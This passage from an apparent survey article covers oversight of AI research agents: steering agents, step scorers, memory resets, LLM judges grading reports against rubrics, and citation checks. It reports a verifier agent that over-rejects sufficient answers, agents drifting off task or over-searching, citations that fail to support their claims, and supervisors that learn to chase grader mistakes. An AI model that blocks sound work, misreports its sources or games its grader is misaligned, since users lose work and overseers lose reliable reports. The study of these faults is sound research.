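The same steering agent also helped search agents it had not been trained with, with gains of 15.78 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 12.01 for Mistral-7B and 5.92 for Phi-4. On the live web, average accuracy rose from 26.46% to 36.32% on Frames, whose questions combine several sources, and from 16.75% to 23.79% on GAIA, a set of practical questions for AI assistants. Average accuracy stayed at 49.50% on a third benchmark, xBench-DeepSearch. All of these search agents are small and old by current standards, and the runs in the main experiment were about a sixth as long as the heat-pump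 agent's.

### A checker that keeps rejecting good answers

Shen and colleagues also count over-rejection as goal drift. Their example is a system with five roles, in which a planner divides the question, two searchers gather evidence in parallel, a verifier reviews it and a summarizer writes the answer. The verifier puts its narrower job of admitting only answers beyond doubt ahead of the goal of answering the question, so it repeatedly rejects a sufficient answer. Each false rejection looks reasonable given the verifier's role, but the rounds of revision can turn a successful run into a failure.

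In this system, the steering agent reviews what one role hands to the next and can pass the work on, attach a note or send it back. Without training, it lowered the score by 1.04 points when it intervened at about a quarter of the turns and by 7.14 when it intervened at every handoff, while the number of turns rose from 9.2 to 24.1. The extra turns suggest that the untrained steering agent had the same fault it was meant to correct. After training, it raised the score by 3.90 points at the lower frequency and by 5.34 at every handoff, with 11.9 turns.

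The results behind that average vary by benchmark. On 2Wiki, whose questions require linking several facts, using the trained supervisor at every handoff raised the score from 38.8 to 56.9. On two of the three benchmarks whose questions need a single fact, it lowered the score by about three points. A supervisor has little to improve on a simple question, but it can still send sound work back for revision.

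### Deciding by rule when to intervene

Even a quick estimate requires a language model to read the history at every step. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* by putting a filter of fixed rules in front of their SupervisorAgent. A model reviews the run only when the filter detects an explicit error, repetitive behaviour such as paging down over and over, or a very long result such as a raw web page. Depending on the trigger, the model can let the agent continue, add a hint, replace the result with a cleaned version or start a separate fact check.

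On GAIA, the supervised system answered 50.91% of the questions correctly, the same as without a supervisor, and used 29.68% fewer tokens. That reduction takes into account the supervisor's own tokens, which averaged 15.45% of the total. Nearly half of the reduction came from cleaning up long results. When Lin and colleagues removed error correction, accuracy fell to 47.88%, and when they removed hints, it fell to 48.48%, losses of only five and four questions out of the 165 in GAIA's validation set. Cleaning can also do harm by removing page structure and signs that text has been cut off, which agents use to decide where to look next.

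During its detour, the heat-pump agent's queries were all new and its pages loaded normally. At most, a long page would have triggered the filter, and the supervisor would have shortened the page without checking whether it was on topic. To catch drift, a check has to compare the work with the goal. *DualSpec* (2026) prompts a large model to judge the recent steps with a yes or no. The model should answer no if the agent is looping, if the search results don't support the final answer, or if the queries are vague or irrelevant to the user's goal. The prompt covers the right faults, but a bare "no" does not show the agent which fault to correct.

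### Scoring the next step before taking it

A supervisor can also choose among several possible next steps instead of commenting on a step the agent has already taken. This is usually done with a process reward model, which scores individual steps, whereas an ordinary reward model scores only the outcome. In *PRInTS* (Lee, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), the agent proposes four next steps, each with some reasoning and a tool call. A small trained model scores them, and the agent carries out only the one with the highest score.

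The score estimates information gain. To create training examples, Lee and colleagues let a model complete the task $M$ times from a given point and record the share $m_t$ of completions that reach the correct answer. The gain from step $t$ is

$$g_t = (m_t - m_{t-1}) \times \frac{M}{2}.$$

If two of eight completions succeed before the step and six of eight after it, the gain is $(0.75 - 0.25) \times 4 = 2$. A negative score means the step made success less likely. The scorer learns to predict this number from the text, so it needs no trial completions when it supervises a real run.

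Average accuracy rose by 9.3 points for Qwen3-32B, 3.9 for the research model Tongyi DeepResearch, and 4.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was tested only on GAIA. Picking the step that looked most relevant added only 1.2 points for Qwen3-32B and 0.6 for Tongyi DeepResearch. Relevance may be too weak a test because most candidate steps are about the right subject.

On part of the test set, the scorer was also more accurate with a running summary of the run (47.2%) than with the full history (39.5%). Any supervisor of a long run faces the same problem with long histories, but a summary could leave out the detour that the supervisor should notice.

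Accuracy improved with up to eight candidates but declined at sixteen. Lee and colleagues attribute the decline to steps that merely look informative. With more candidates, the scorer is more likely to score one of these steps above a candidate that already gives the correct final answer, which causes the agent to over-search until it runs out of steps.

*Seer* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds one model that predicts what each proposed search or page visit would return and another that scores the imagined continuation. The system runs only the chosen action and discards the imagined results, so they can't end up as evidence in the answer. Accuracy on GAIA rose from 13.6% to 41.7% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 22.3% to 50.5% for one with 9 billion. Averaged over all the benchmarks in a preliminary comparison, the gains were smaller, from 8.3% to 18.8% and from 14.2%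 to 25.2%. The training labels are crude because every stage of a run that ended in a wrong answer counts as zero, even if its early steps were good.

### Resetting and redirecting the search

Some searches go wrong because the agent settles on one plausible direction before it has the evidence to compare it with others. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, found that agents often do this and that later searches reinforce the choice. Their remedy, HypoSearch, first explores several hypotheses in short, separate branches and compares what each has found. It raised Qwen3.5-122B's score from 46.7 to 60.0 on BC-small, one of four benchmarks, with fewer tool calls than five independent runs.

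A note to an agent that has gone off track changes its next action but leaves the misleading pages in its context. *Traverse* (Ma, Aster and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent clear that context itself. After every tool call, the agent sees how many tokens and turns remain. It can call a tool named Seal Memory when it judges that the search has stalled. It then writes down what it has verified, where sources conflict, which paths were dead ends, which leads remain and what to do next, and starts again with only the original question and this memory.

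In one published run, the agent had to identify a Japanese baseball player and assumed he was on his team's current roster. After repeated failures, it wrote that it was "running in circles" and reset, recording that the assumption had failed. It then searched former players and found him.

Ma and colleagues compared this with automatic summarizing, which starts when the context is 90% full. On 185 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, accuracy was 65.23% when the agent chose when to reset and 54.95% with the automatic rule. The agent typically made its first reset after 67 turns, while the first automatic reset typically came after 217. But runs in which the agent chose when to reset also averaged 217.7 turns, compared with 112.2 under the automatic rule, so some of the benefit may come from the additional searching.

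When Ma and colleagues trained the agent by rewarding or penalizing every part of a run according to its final answer, accuracy on these questions fell from 60.4% to 51.7% and the agent almost stopped resetting. If a run recovered after a reset, this method also rewarded the misguided search before it. Training only on the part after the last reset gave 65.2% accuracy. The complete system, which also checks its answer before submitting it, reached 72.83% on all of BrowseComp, compared with 61.0% for the model it started from.

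A fresh start could help against goal drift, since Menon and colleagues found that several models kept drifting when they inherited a history in which an agent had already drifted. But the agent that drifted also writes the memory carried into the fresh start. The heat-pump agent could have listed carbon prices as its most promising lead, and a later reset could have carried the 36,000 figure forward as a verified fact. The agent would also have had to notice that something was wrong, which is harder when every search turns up something new.

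### When there is no known answer

All the trained supervisors above learned from questions with known answers. The steering agent's reward depends on overlap with a reference answer, and PRInTS counts completions that reach the correct answer. For Seer, Zhou and colleagues had a judge compare each final answer with the answer key. Ma and colleagues also discarded any training question if they found a second answer that fitted it, which would have excluded the open-ended question of why heat-pump sales changed.

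Methods that reward single steps during an agent's training often depend on the answer too. *ABSeeker* (2026) gives each step a base score of 1.0 and in one example adds 0.8 for finding a correct clue, which requires a list of the clues for that question. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes CriticSearch, whose critic receives the complete run and the correct answer, and PPR, which judges steps by principles such as relevance and consistency. *ARBOR* (2026) uses rubrics to compare runs on the same question, so the scores can still differ when all the runs succeed or all fail. The criteria in PPR and ARBOR could apply to open-ended work, though ARBOR adds its rubric scores to a base reward rather than replacing it.

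A trained supervisor can be used on open-ended questions because it needs a reference answer only during training. How well this works is uncertain. A supervisor trained on short factual answers might treat the sales figure for the third year as the end of the task and steer the agent away from the causes. A developer could instead train one on reports by replacing the reference answer with a grader's score, since the priority formula needs only a number for each finished run. Every training state would then require ten complete reports, two for each of the four notes and two without a note. The supervisor would also learn to produce whatever the grader rewards, including what it rewards by mistake.

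## Grading the finished report against a rubric

An LLM judge can mark the agent's finished report against a rubric, and a formula can turn the marks into a score. This doesn't require a reference answer, but somebody still has to decide what a good report must contain.

### From criteria to a score

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, use a typical formula. Each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$ between −5 and 5. The judge's verdict $m_i$ is 1 if the report satisfies the criterion, 0.5 if it does so partially and 0 if it does not. The score is

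$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}.$$

Faults, such as false statements or tangents, have negative weights. A report that meets every positive criterion and has none of the faults scores 100%, while a very bad one can score below zero.

A rubric for the heat-pump question could have five lines. The agent's report is well written and cites the smaller subsidy as the cause, as the installer's blog did, but it gives third-year sales as 36,000, and half of it is about energy policy.

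| Criterion | Weight | Agent's report | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives third-year sales as 54,000 | +5 | Not met | 0 |
| Names the smaller subsidy as a cause of the fall | +3 | Met | 3 |
| Names at least one other documented cause | +3 | Not met | 0 |
| Is clear to a reader without technical knowledge | +2 | Met | 2 |
| Spends a third or more of its length on something other than heat-pump sales | −4 | Fault present | −4 |

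The positive weights add up to 13, so the score is 1/13, or about 8%. A polished report that covered only electricity reform would earn 2 points for clarity and lose 4, for a score of −15%. If the rubric covered only general qualities such as clarity, depth and citation, the same report could get full marks.

The fifth line is still not strict enough. Suppose the agent corrects the figure and adds the missing causes but keeps the long detour into energy policy. The report now scores 9/13, or 69%, and passes if the pass mark is 60%. To prevent this, the developer needs a separate rule that rejects any report with this fault, whatever its total. Sharma and colleagues call a criterion mandatory if its weight is 4 or 5, positive or negative, but their formula adds mandatory criteria to the total like any others, so a report can fail one and still score well.

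Whoever writes the first line must already know that the figure is 54,000. Benchmark authors can work out the answers in advance, but an agent in daily use constantly gets new questions. The developer could instead require the report to take its sales figures from the heating association or official statistics. A judge could check that from the citations, and the report based on the installer's blog would fail, but the judge would have to open the source to check the number itself.

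### How commercial agents scored

Sharma and colleagues wrote 101 research requests, each with a rubric of 20 to 43 criteria (2,593 in total). The work took more than 2,800 hours. One expert drafted each request and its rubric, a second reviewed them and a third made the final adjustments. No language model wrote any of the criteria. The experts had strong technical backgrounds and were skilled at designing tasks. They worked only on subjects they were familiar with, but were not necessarily specialists in them.

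Gemini's Deep Research scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. When partly met criteria counted as failures, the scores fell to 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7%. Implicit requirements and synthesizing information accounted for 45% to 50% of the failures. An implicit requirement is something a well-informed reader would expect without asking for it. In the heat-pump case, this might be a warning that a fall in one year is not enough to establish a trend.

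These scores are for products from 2025, and the ranking may not hold elsewhere. *DRACO* (2026), another benchmark with rubrics, compared later versions of the three agents, along with Claude Opus, and Perplexity came first in every domain and category. The tasks and criteria also differed, so it is hard to tell what moved Perplexity from last place to first.

Longer reports also tended to score higher in Sharma and colleagues' tests, with correlations of roughly 0.24 to 0.28 for Gemini and OpenAI. They think this is mostly because longer reports contain more of the required information, though they can't rule out a bias towards length. Either way, a rubric with only positive criteria rewards an agent for adding material but doesn't penalize tangents, so criteria with negative weights are especially important for keeping an agent on task.

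### How often judges and people agree

The scores depend on the judge's verdicts, so Sharma and colleagues compared three judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) with nine human experts on 303 reports. They measured agreement with F1, averaged over the possible verdicts. For a verdict such as "satisfied", F1 combines the share of the judge's "satisfied" marks that the experts also gave with the share of the experts' "satisfied" marks that the judge also gave. An F1 of 1 means perfect agreement.

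Agreement ranged from 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and from 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish good work from bad. But the drop is partly due to the measure, because random guessing would score about 0.5 with two equally common verdicts and only about 0.33 with three. The judges beat guessing by a similar margin in both cases. Binary marking still has a practical advantage, because it gives developers a clear answer on each criterion when they must decide whether to accept a report.

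Agreement also depended on how the criteria were worded. Adding a few short examples to a criterion raised agreement by 1 to 4 points, but having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered agreement by 15 to 22 points. This suggests that having a model write a new rubric for every request may be risky, although rewriting an expert's criterion is a somewhat different task from drafting one from scratch.

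*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) isolates the judge's basic task, which is to read a request, a finished report and one criterion, and answer yes or no to whether the report meets the criterion. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, contains 1,615 such cases from deep research and 843 from coding. Two groups of people labelled every case independently, and the researchers settled the disagreements.

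The measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of satisfied criteria that the judge marks as satisfied and the share of unsatisfied criteria that it marks as unsatisfied. Guessing gives 50%. On deep research, the best of 18 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7%, about the same as the human groups' average of 94.5%. The worst, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small and old model, scored 51.6%. The other 16 scored between 85.6% and 92.2%.

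These results are not directly comparable with the earlier F1 scores, though they look much better. Most of the judges are newer, and the researchers checked the human labels more carefully. They also removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as one that demanded "the most up-to-date information" without giving a date. The results therefore show how well judges apply clear criteria, whereas a rubric written in a hurry will contain some unclear ones.

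Peng and colleagues found that judges commonly erred by accepting partial evidence as fully meeting a criterion or by adding requirements that the criterion did not contain. In one case, a criterion required all information to come from 2019 to 2023. Gemini accepted the report because of its stated time frame and missed older evidence in the body. A judge could similarly accept a report that gives heat-pump sales as its topic in the introduction but then discusses the electricity market.

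### Getting better verdicts from a judge

A developer might hope to correct such errors by asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict. If each answer is right with probability $p$ and the answers are independent, the chance that a majority of three is right is

$$P_3 = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

If a judge has probability $p = 0.8$ of grading a criterion correctly in a single vote, taking the majority of three votes raises the chance of a correct verdict to about 0.90. With $p = 0.4$, it lowers the chance to about 0.35, because voting reinforces the judge's usual mistake. In tests with six models on a fifth of RuVerBench, using up to nine votes added at most 1.2 points on deep research.

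Adding a different model as a second judge may be more useful than repeating votes from the same one. When judging deep research, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made sets of errors that overlapped by only 16.1% on average. Gemini and GPT-5.4 tended to be lenient, while Claude was strict about facts and formatting. Peng and colleagues tested repeated votes from one model, not mixed panels, so the benefit of combining these judges is still a guess.

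Prompting the judge to be strict and require explicit and complete satisfaction lowered accuracy on deep research by 2.5 to 4.0 points for four of the six models and raised it by no more than 1.0 point for the other two.

Marking several criteria in one call saves money because the judge reads the report once for all of them. On deep research, marking two, three or four criteria per call changed accuracy by between +2.3 and -6.5 points. Five of the six models lost accuracy with three criteria per call, but the losses were smaller with four. On coding, marking four or five criteria per call often lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. The coding judge has to read the agent's entire trajectory, which averages 49,400 tokens, compared with 7,100 for a research report. A judge that marks several criteria per call on a research agent's trajectory instead of its report might be similarly less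 accurate.

Even a fairly accurate judge can make a pass mark unreliable. Suppose a rubric has 26 equally weighted criteria, about the average in the benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, and the judge has a 10% chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others. With a pass mark of 60%, a report must satisfy 16 criteria to pass. The judge would reject a report that really satisfies 17 about 31% of the time, and pass one that satisfies only 14 about 12% of the time. Much of this random error averages out when agents are compared over many reports, but a guardrail judges one report at a time. A developer should therefore treat scores close to the pass mark as uncertain and perhaps send those reports to a second judge or a person.

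### Many small criteria or one overall score

Sharma and colleagues argue for fine-grained criteria because each one checks specific content instead of relying on a general impression. But *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, found that splitting the rubric into subcriteria made grading less accurate. It recommends giving the judge one rubric in one call and asking for one score.

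The RAND team tested this splitting on 235 school essays and 596 AI responses to harmful requests. Experts had graded each essay from 1 to 6 overall and scored each response from 0 to 3 for how fully it complied. In the split version, a language model divided the rubric into subcriteria, and an optimizer set their weights using artificial examples. The team measured the average distance between the automated and expert scores as a fraction of the scale.

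The single rubric did better than the split one in all ten comparisons, across five judges and both tasks. The difference on essays could be tiny. GPT-4.1's error was 0.134 with the single rubric and 0.136 with the split one, while GPT-4o's was 0.119 and 0.155. The gap was larger on harmful requests, where GPT-4.1's error was 0.098 and 0.235. The study's headline result, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the single rubric with baseline graders that used other, generally weaker models, so it does not show how much splitting the rubric increases error.

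These findings are compatible with the case for fine-grained criteria in research reports, because the two studies measure different things. Dev and colleagues tested whether a total built from parts matches an expert's overall score, while Sharma and colleagues tested whether a judge and a person give the same verdict on each part. A judge could mark every criterion correctly and still produce a total that no expert would give, if the weights are wrong or the rubric omits something important. Neither study tested whether a weighted total matches experts' overall opinion of a research report.

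The tasks also differ, because an essay grade reflects how argument, structure and language work together, which is hard to divide into parts, while a report's sales figure can be checked separately from its explanation of the subsidy. The closest RAND comparison used 48 answers about biology techniques, each with an expert's list of up to 22 items. Marking the items in separate calls increased the error for GPT-4.1, from 0.120 to 0.144, but reduced it for GPT-4o mini, from 0.175 to 0.148, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 0.263 to 0.155. With so few answers, most of these differences could be due to chance, though the larger models may cope better with a long list. All five judges were older models without extended reasoning.

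The studies agree that grading can get worse when a language model elaborates the rubric. A model wrote the split rubrics. When Dev and colleagues had a model refine the original rubric instead of splitting it, error on harmful requests rose from 0.098 to 0.436 for GPT-4.1, although error on essays hardly changed. For open-ended research, a short list of specific criteria that a person has checked seems safer than a long one that a model has expanded. Whether the judge marks the criteria together or separately matters less, and the developer can decide by testing both methods on a sample of reports that people have already graded.

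### A validation that may flatter the judge

Published checks of LLM judges can look more convincing than they are. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) present DualGraph, a research agent that keeps a map of the knowledge it has gathered separate from the outline of its report. LLM judges scored DualGraph on several benchmarks, so the team also tested how far people trusted such scores, using five reports from DualGraph and five from OpenAI Deep Research, with 254 criteria across the ten. Five annotators with research experience read each report and the benchmark's reference report, then marked the judge's score and reasoning on every criterion as "reasonable" or "unreasonable".

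All five raters endorsed the judge on 225 of the 254 criteria (88.6%), and 97.5% of the 1,270 individual ratings were favourable. Shi and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the judge is reliable.

The remaining 29 criteria drew only 32 objections in total, so a majority of annotators can have rejected at most one of the judge's 254 verdicts. Such high agreement is hard to reconcile with RuVerBench, where even the best judge made errors on clear yes-or-no criteria and the two human groups disagreed with each other on nearly a tenth of the cases.

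The design probably explains much of this. The annotators evaluated a score that came with a written justification, and a plausible justification can lead people to accept a score they would not have given themselves. Shi and colleagues do not describe the annotators giving their own scores. "Reasonable" is also a lower standard than "correct", since an annotator who would have given 6 out of 10 may find 7 reasonable. A stricter test would have people score the reports before they see the judge's verdicts, then compare the two sets of scores.

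The study shows that the judge seldom gave scores these readers found absurd, but it can't support fine distinctions between systems. On one benchmark, DualGraph with GPT-5 scored 53.08 and Gemini's research agent scored 52.54, and a sample of ten reports is weak evidence about whether a half-point gap is real.

### Scores for developers and scores that stop the work

Anthropic describes its research system as using a lead agent that delegates parts of a question to specialized subagents working in parallel. A single LLM judge evaluated the system's outputs for factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and tool efficiency, according to Aktagon's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's account. Developers began with about 20 representative queries because early changes could have large effects. For example, a small change to a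 prompt might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%.

In this account, engineers used all five scores during development to check whether a new version worked better than the last. With 20 queries, a rise from 6 successes to 16 is easy to see, but one extra success could be luck. This use in development doesn't establish that a low score could stop a report from reaching a user.

Some of the five criteria would also suit that second job better than others. Tool efficiency helps a developer find wasted searches, but an inefficient run can still produce a sound report, and rejecting that report would waste even more work. Incompleteness is a better reason to hold a report back. Checking for it might still miss the heat-pump agent's detour, because a report can answer the whole question and then continue into energy policy.

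DualGraph uses scores from a language model to decide when the agent should stop searching. After each round of searching, the model scores the report's outline for instruction following, depth, breadth, balance, support and insight. The agent writes the report once all six scores exceed their thresholds, or after five rounds. In tests on 100 tasks, DualGraph stopped after an average of 3.23 rounds, and 19% of the runs reached the fifth round.

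If this judge is too lenient, the agent starts writing before it has enough evidence, and if it is too strict, the agent keeps searching unnecessarily. The annotators in the study by Shi and colleagues reviewed scores for finished reports, so their approval does not show how well a judge decides when the research is complete. An outline that passes all six thresholds can still lead to a flawed report, because the agent can misstate a figure when it writes the text.

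## Checking each claim against its source

A claim check opens each cited page and compares it with the sentence that cites it. It can detect that the report says 36,000 where the heating association published 54,000, which a judge that reads only the report cannot do. Each verdict covers one claim and one source, so the agent can act on it directly, but a long report may need hundreds of verdicts.

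### From a report to a list of verdicts

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, built a typical pipeline in which an ordinary program finds the links in the report and cuts the text into sentences. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but one sentence can contain several claims. "Sales fell to 36,000 because the government cut the subsidy" contains a number and a cause, and a page might contradict the number while supporting the cause. A language model can split the sentence further, but it may drop a qualifier such as "according to one installer".

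The program then pairs each sentence with a source. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Models often cite this way, but the rule can also check sentences against a page that was never meant to support them. Models also tend to cite a fact only the first time they mention it, so *Thomson* (2026) tests whether a claim without support in its own paragraph follows from claims already verified elsewhere in the report. A check that starts from the links would miss sentences with no citation, so *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) verifies uncited claims as well.

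Next, the program opens the page. Some pages are unreadable because of paywalls or blocks on automated visitors, which is not evidence against the claim. A verification prompt in *CompareDR* (2026) therefore has a separate verdict for insufficient material. Without it, a guardrail would delete sound claims merely because they came from a subscription journal. The prompt also rules out search snippets as proof.

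A language model then checks whether the page deals with the same subject as the claim and whether it supports the claim. The installer's blog easily passes the first check, but its figures work out at 54,000, so the claim of 36,000 fails the second. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) gives a real example, in which a report dated the end of a British investigation into Amazon to February 2024. The report cited the correct government page, but the timetable on that page gave 3 November. Between 10% and 20% of the claims in that benchmark could not be verified from their citations.

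*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) tests a claim with several citations against each source separately. If one page gives a figure for the second year and another gives it for the third, a claim that the figure fell between those years could fail against both pages, even though together they support it.

The right fix depends on why a claim failed. If the cited page contradicts a number in the claim, the agent can correct it. If the page supports only a weaker statement, the agent can narrow the claim. To prevent such overstatement, a writing prompt in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) tells the model to give the conditions behind each result and not to merge separate findings into a stronger conclusion. If the claim is true but the source is bad, the agent needs to find a new source. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, one report gave the correct price for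 Synopsys's purchase of Ansys, $35 billion, but cited a page that had never existed. Deleting a claim makes sense only when none of these repairs works. A repaired sentence is a new claim, so it needs its own check.

### Separate agents for extracting, planning and verifying

*Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a fact-checking process split among five agents. The extract agent breaks a paragraph into checkable points, such as dates, places, core figures and causal events. The plan agent decides which points need verification and what type of source would settle each one. The verify agent searches several sources and compares them. The replan agent adjusts the plan as results come in. The report agent marks each point as supported, refuted or doubtful and attaches the evidence.

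For the heat-pump report, the extract agent would separate the figure of 36,000 from the claim about the subsidy. The plan agent might specify official statistics for the figure and market analysis for the subsidy claim. The verify agent would then probably find the association's release, even though the report cited only the blog. This goes further than a citation check, which tests only whether the cited page supports the claim, not whether the claim is true.

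StepFun used this workflow to produce training examples, starting from several thousand paragraphs with known verdicts. A judge model filtered out examples whose conclusions did not follow from the evidence collected for them. StepFun wanted a single model to learn the habit of verifying, and the report does not describe the five agents as a guardrail on finished work. Training of this kind may not be enough, since Yu and colleagues found many weakly grounded reports from a framework of the same name.

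### How often citations fail

Onweller and colleagues ran their pipeline on reports from 14 models. For 12 of them, more than 94% of the cited links worked. All 11 commercial models scored above 80% on relevance. But the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 38.9% (GPT-5 Mini) to 76.8% (Claude Opus 4.5) among the commercial models, and was 24.4% for the weakest open model. Readers who click on a citation will usually find a working page on the right subject, so they may trust the citation more than they should.

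Results on HalluHard, a benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, show a similar gap. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, web search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's rate of non-existent references on research questions from 38.6% to 7%, and its rate of claims not supported by their source from 83.9% to 29.5%.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls for two of the 14 models. The table gives the share of citations that passed the support check.

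| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The headline drop of approximately 42% on average is in percentage points, since GPT-5.4 lost 61.9 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22.1. In relative terms, the average of the two models fell by 53%, from 79.3% to 37.3%. The average is also not very informative, because the two models' results differed so much.

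The proposed explanation is information overload, meaning that a model with more pages to combine is more likely to mix up their facts. Claude Opus 4.6's steady decline fits this. GPT-5.4's decline is harder to explain because it was uneven, with a loss of 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, 9 points over the next 90 calls, and 20 more at the end. Some of these drops could be due to chance, since the samples may be small. A score of 78.6%, for example, is what 11 sound citations out of 14 would give. The main comparison may also have used fewer queries than reported. Onweller and colleagues report using 130, but success rates such as 83.3% and 16.7% are impossible with 130 queries and match 25 and 5 out of 30.

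If the effect is real, it suggests that long runs need a claim check more than short ones. It doesn't follow that agents should search less, because the test measured whether citations were accurate, and an agent limited to two calls could cite two pages perfectly and miss most of the answer.

### Whether a small model can do the checking

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) compared eight judges on this task in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* Their Deep-Research Citation Benchmark is one long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, with 624 pairs of claims and citations. Judges must decide whether each cited source is relevant to the claim and whether it supports the claim, for a total of 1,248 verdicts. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into many of the pairs, such as by changing a date, swapping cause and effect, or linking to a page on something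 else.

Six language models agreed on 870 decisions, which a human reviewer then confirmed. The reviewer also settled the other 378, which were the hard cases. The measure below is again F1, here for accepted citations. Costs are multiples of the cheapest judge's cost per decision, at June 2026 prices.

| Judge | Relative cost | Relevance (F1) | Support (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.649 |
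| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.710 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.671 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.708 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.726 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.750 |

GPT-5-mini did best on relevance, at less than a twentieth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence intervals of all eight judges overlap on support, so Leung and colleagues treat the judges as statistically tied. This overlap doesn't show that they are equally good. Only about 115 of the 624 pairs had real support, which makes the intervals wide, and a test comparing the judges pair by pair might have found differences.

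The two top scorers, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, also had an advantage because they were among the six models that helped set the correct answers. When all six agreed, their shared answer counted as correct. The hard cases are a fairer comparison. On those, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance with 0.832, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.672 on support, behind GPT-5.4-mini at 0.780. This is fairly good evidence for using small models to check relevance, and the results don't justify paying 49 times as much for the support check. But they come from a single artificial report, and newer models have since replaced the most expensive judges.

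Human review isn't fully reliable either. In *DeepFact* (2026), unassisted PhD-level specialists correctly judged only 60.8% of a set of verifiable report claims. Checking whether one page supports one sentence should be easier than judging whether a claim is true, but a single reviewer will still make some mistakes.

Judges with similar F1 scores can also make very different errors. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18.3% of the citations that supported their claims, while GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47.0%. The published F1 scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 14% of the unsupported citations and GPT-OSS-120B only about 2%. If a report had 100 cited claims, 80 of them supported, and a guardrail deleted every claim the judge rejected, then at these rates GPT-5.4-mini would delete about 15 supported claims and leave 3 unsupported ones. GPT-OSS-120B would leave at most one unsupported claim but delete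 about 38 supported ones, nearly half of the report's supported claims.

Leung and colleagues conclude that the judges' main problem is being too strict with good citations, since they caught about 86% of even the subtlest edits. This strictness may come partly from the prompt, which treats missing or unverifiable facts the same as contradicted ones. A developer who wants to repair claims needs that distinction. The relevance prompt overlaps too much with the other question because it is also about whether the page provides supporting information, and judges often disagreed about pages that were on topic but contradicted the claim.

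These error rates suggest that the support rates published in the 14-model study may be too low. If 70% of a report's citations were sound, GPT-5.4-mini as the judge would put the figure at about 61%, and GPT-OSS-120B would put it at about 38%. A constant bias cannot explain why GPT-5.4 fell from 79% to 17%, but judge error could have contributed if deeper research produced claims that were harder to judge.

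### Writing from claims that already have a source

*Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026) changes how agents write reports, as well as checking them for errors afterward. Its audit, ClaimProbe, splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the agent retrieved. It measures hallucination, misattribution (crediting a claim to the wrong source), the state of the citations, and how many of the necessary facts the report includes. Strong research agents omitted key evidence and misattributed claims even while their rubric scores stayed stable.

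Rubric scores can miss hallucinated claims, and in *AgenticFinBench* (2026) an audit for such claims changed which agent ranked first. On 230 financial questions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in one agent framework had the highest rubric score, but it lost 7.58 points in the audit and fell to fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol in another framework lost only 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first. The audit counted a claim as hallucinated only if the agent's own run did not support it and outside evidence refuted it, so agents were not penalized for claims that were merely hard to confirm.

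Wu also introduces ClaimWriter, which extracts facts from the sources and links each one to where it came from. It then assigns these facts to the sections of an outline based on the user's question, and drafts each section from its assigned facts. Wu replaced the report writer in three existing research frameworks with ClaimWriter and left the rest unchanged. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and the share of necessary facts in the report rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, with little change in overall quality.

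This order of work prevents errors because the writer no longer has to remember which of 40 pages a number came from. An ordinary writer composes a sentence from everything in its context and then looks for a citation, so it can merge two findings or credit the association's figure to the blog. A checker then has to work out which part of the sentence came from where. A writer that starts from a record containing "54,000 units, third year, national heating association" and the source's address has the citation before it writes the sentence. Omitted facts are also easier to notice, because a program can list the records that no section used. When a source changes, only the sentences linked to it need rewriting. Wu found that ClaimWriter carried such changes into the report more often than other updating methods, and at lower cost.

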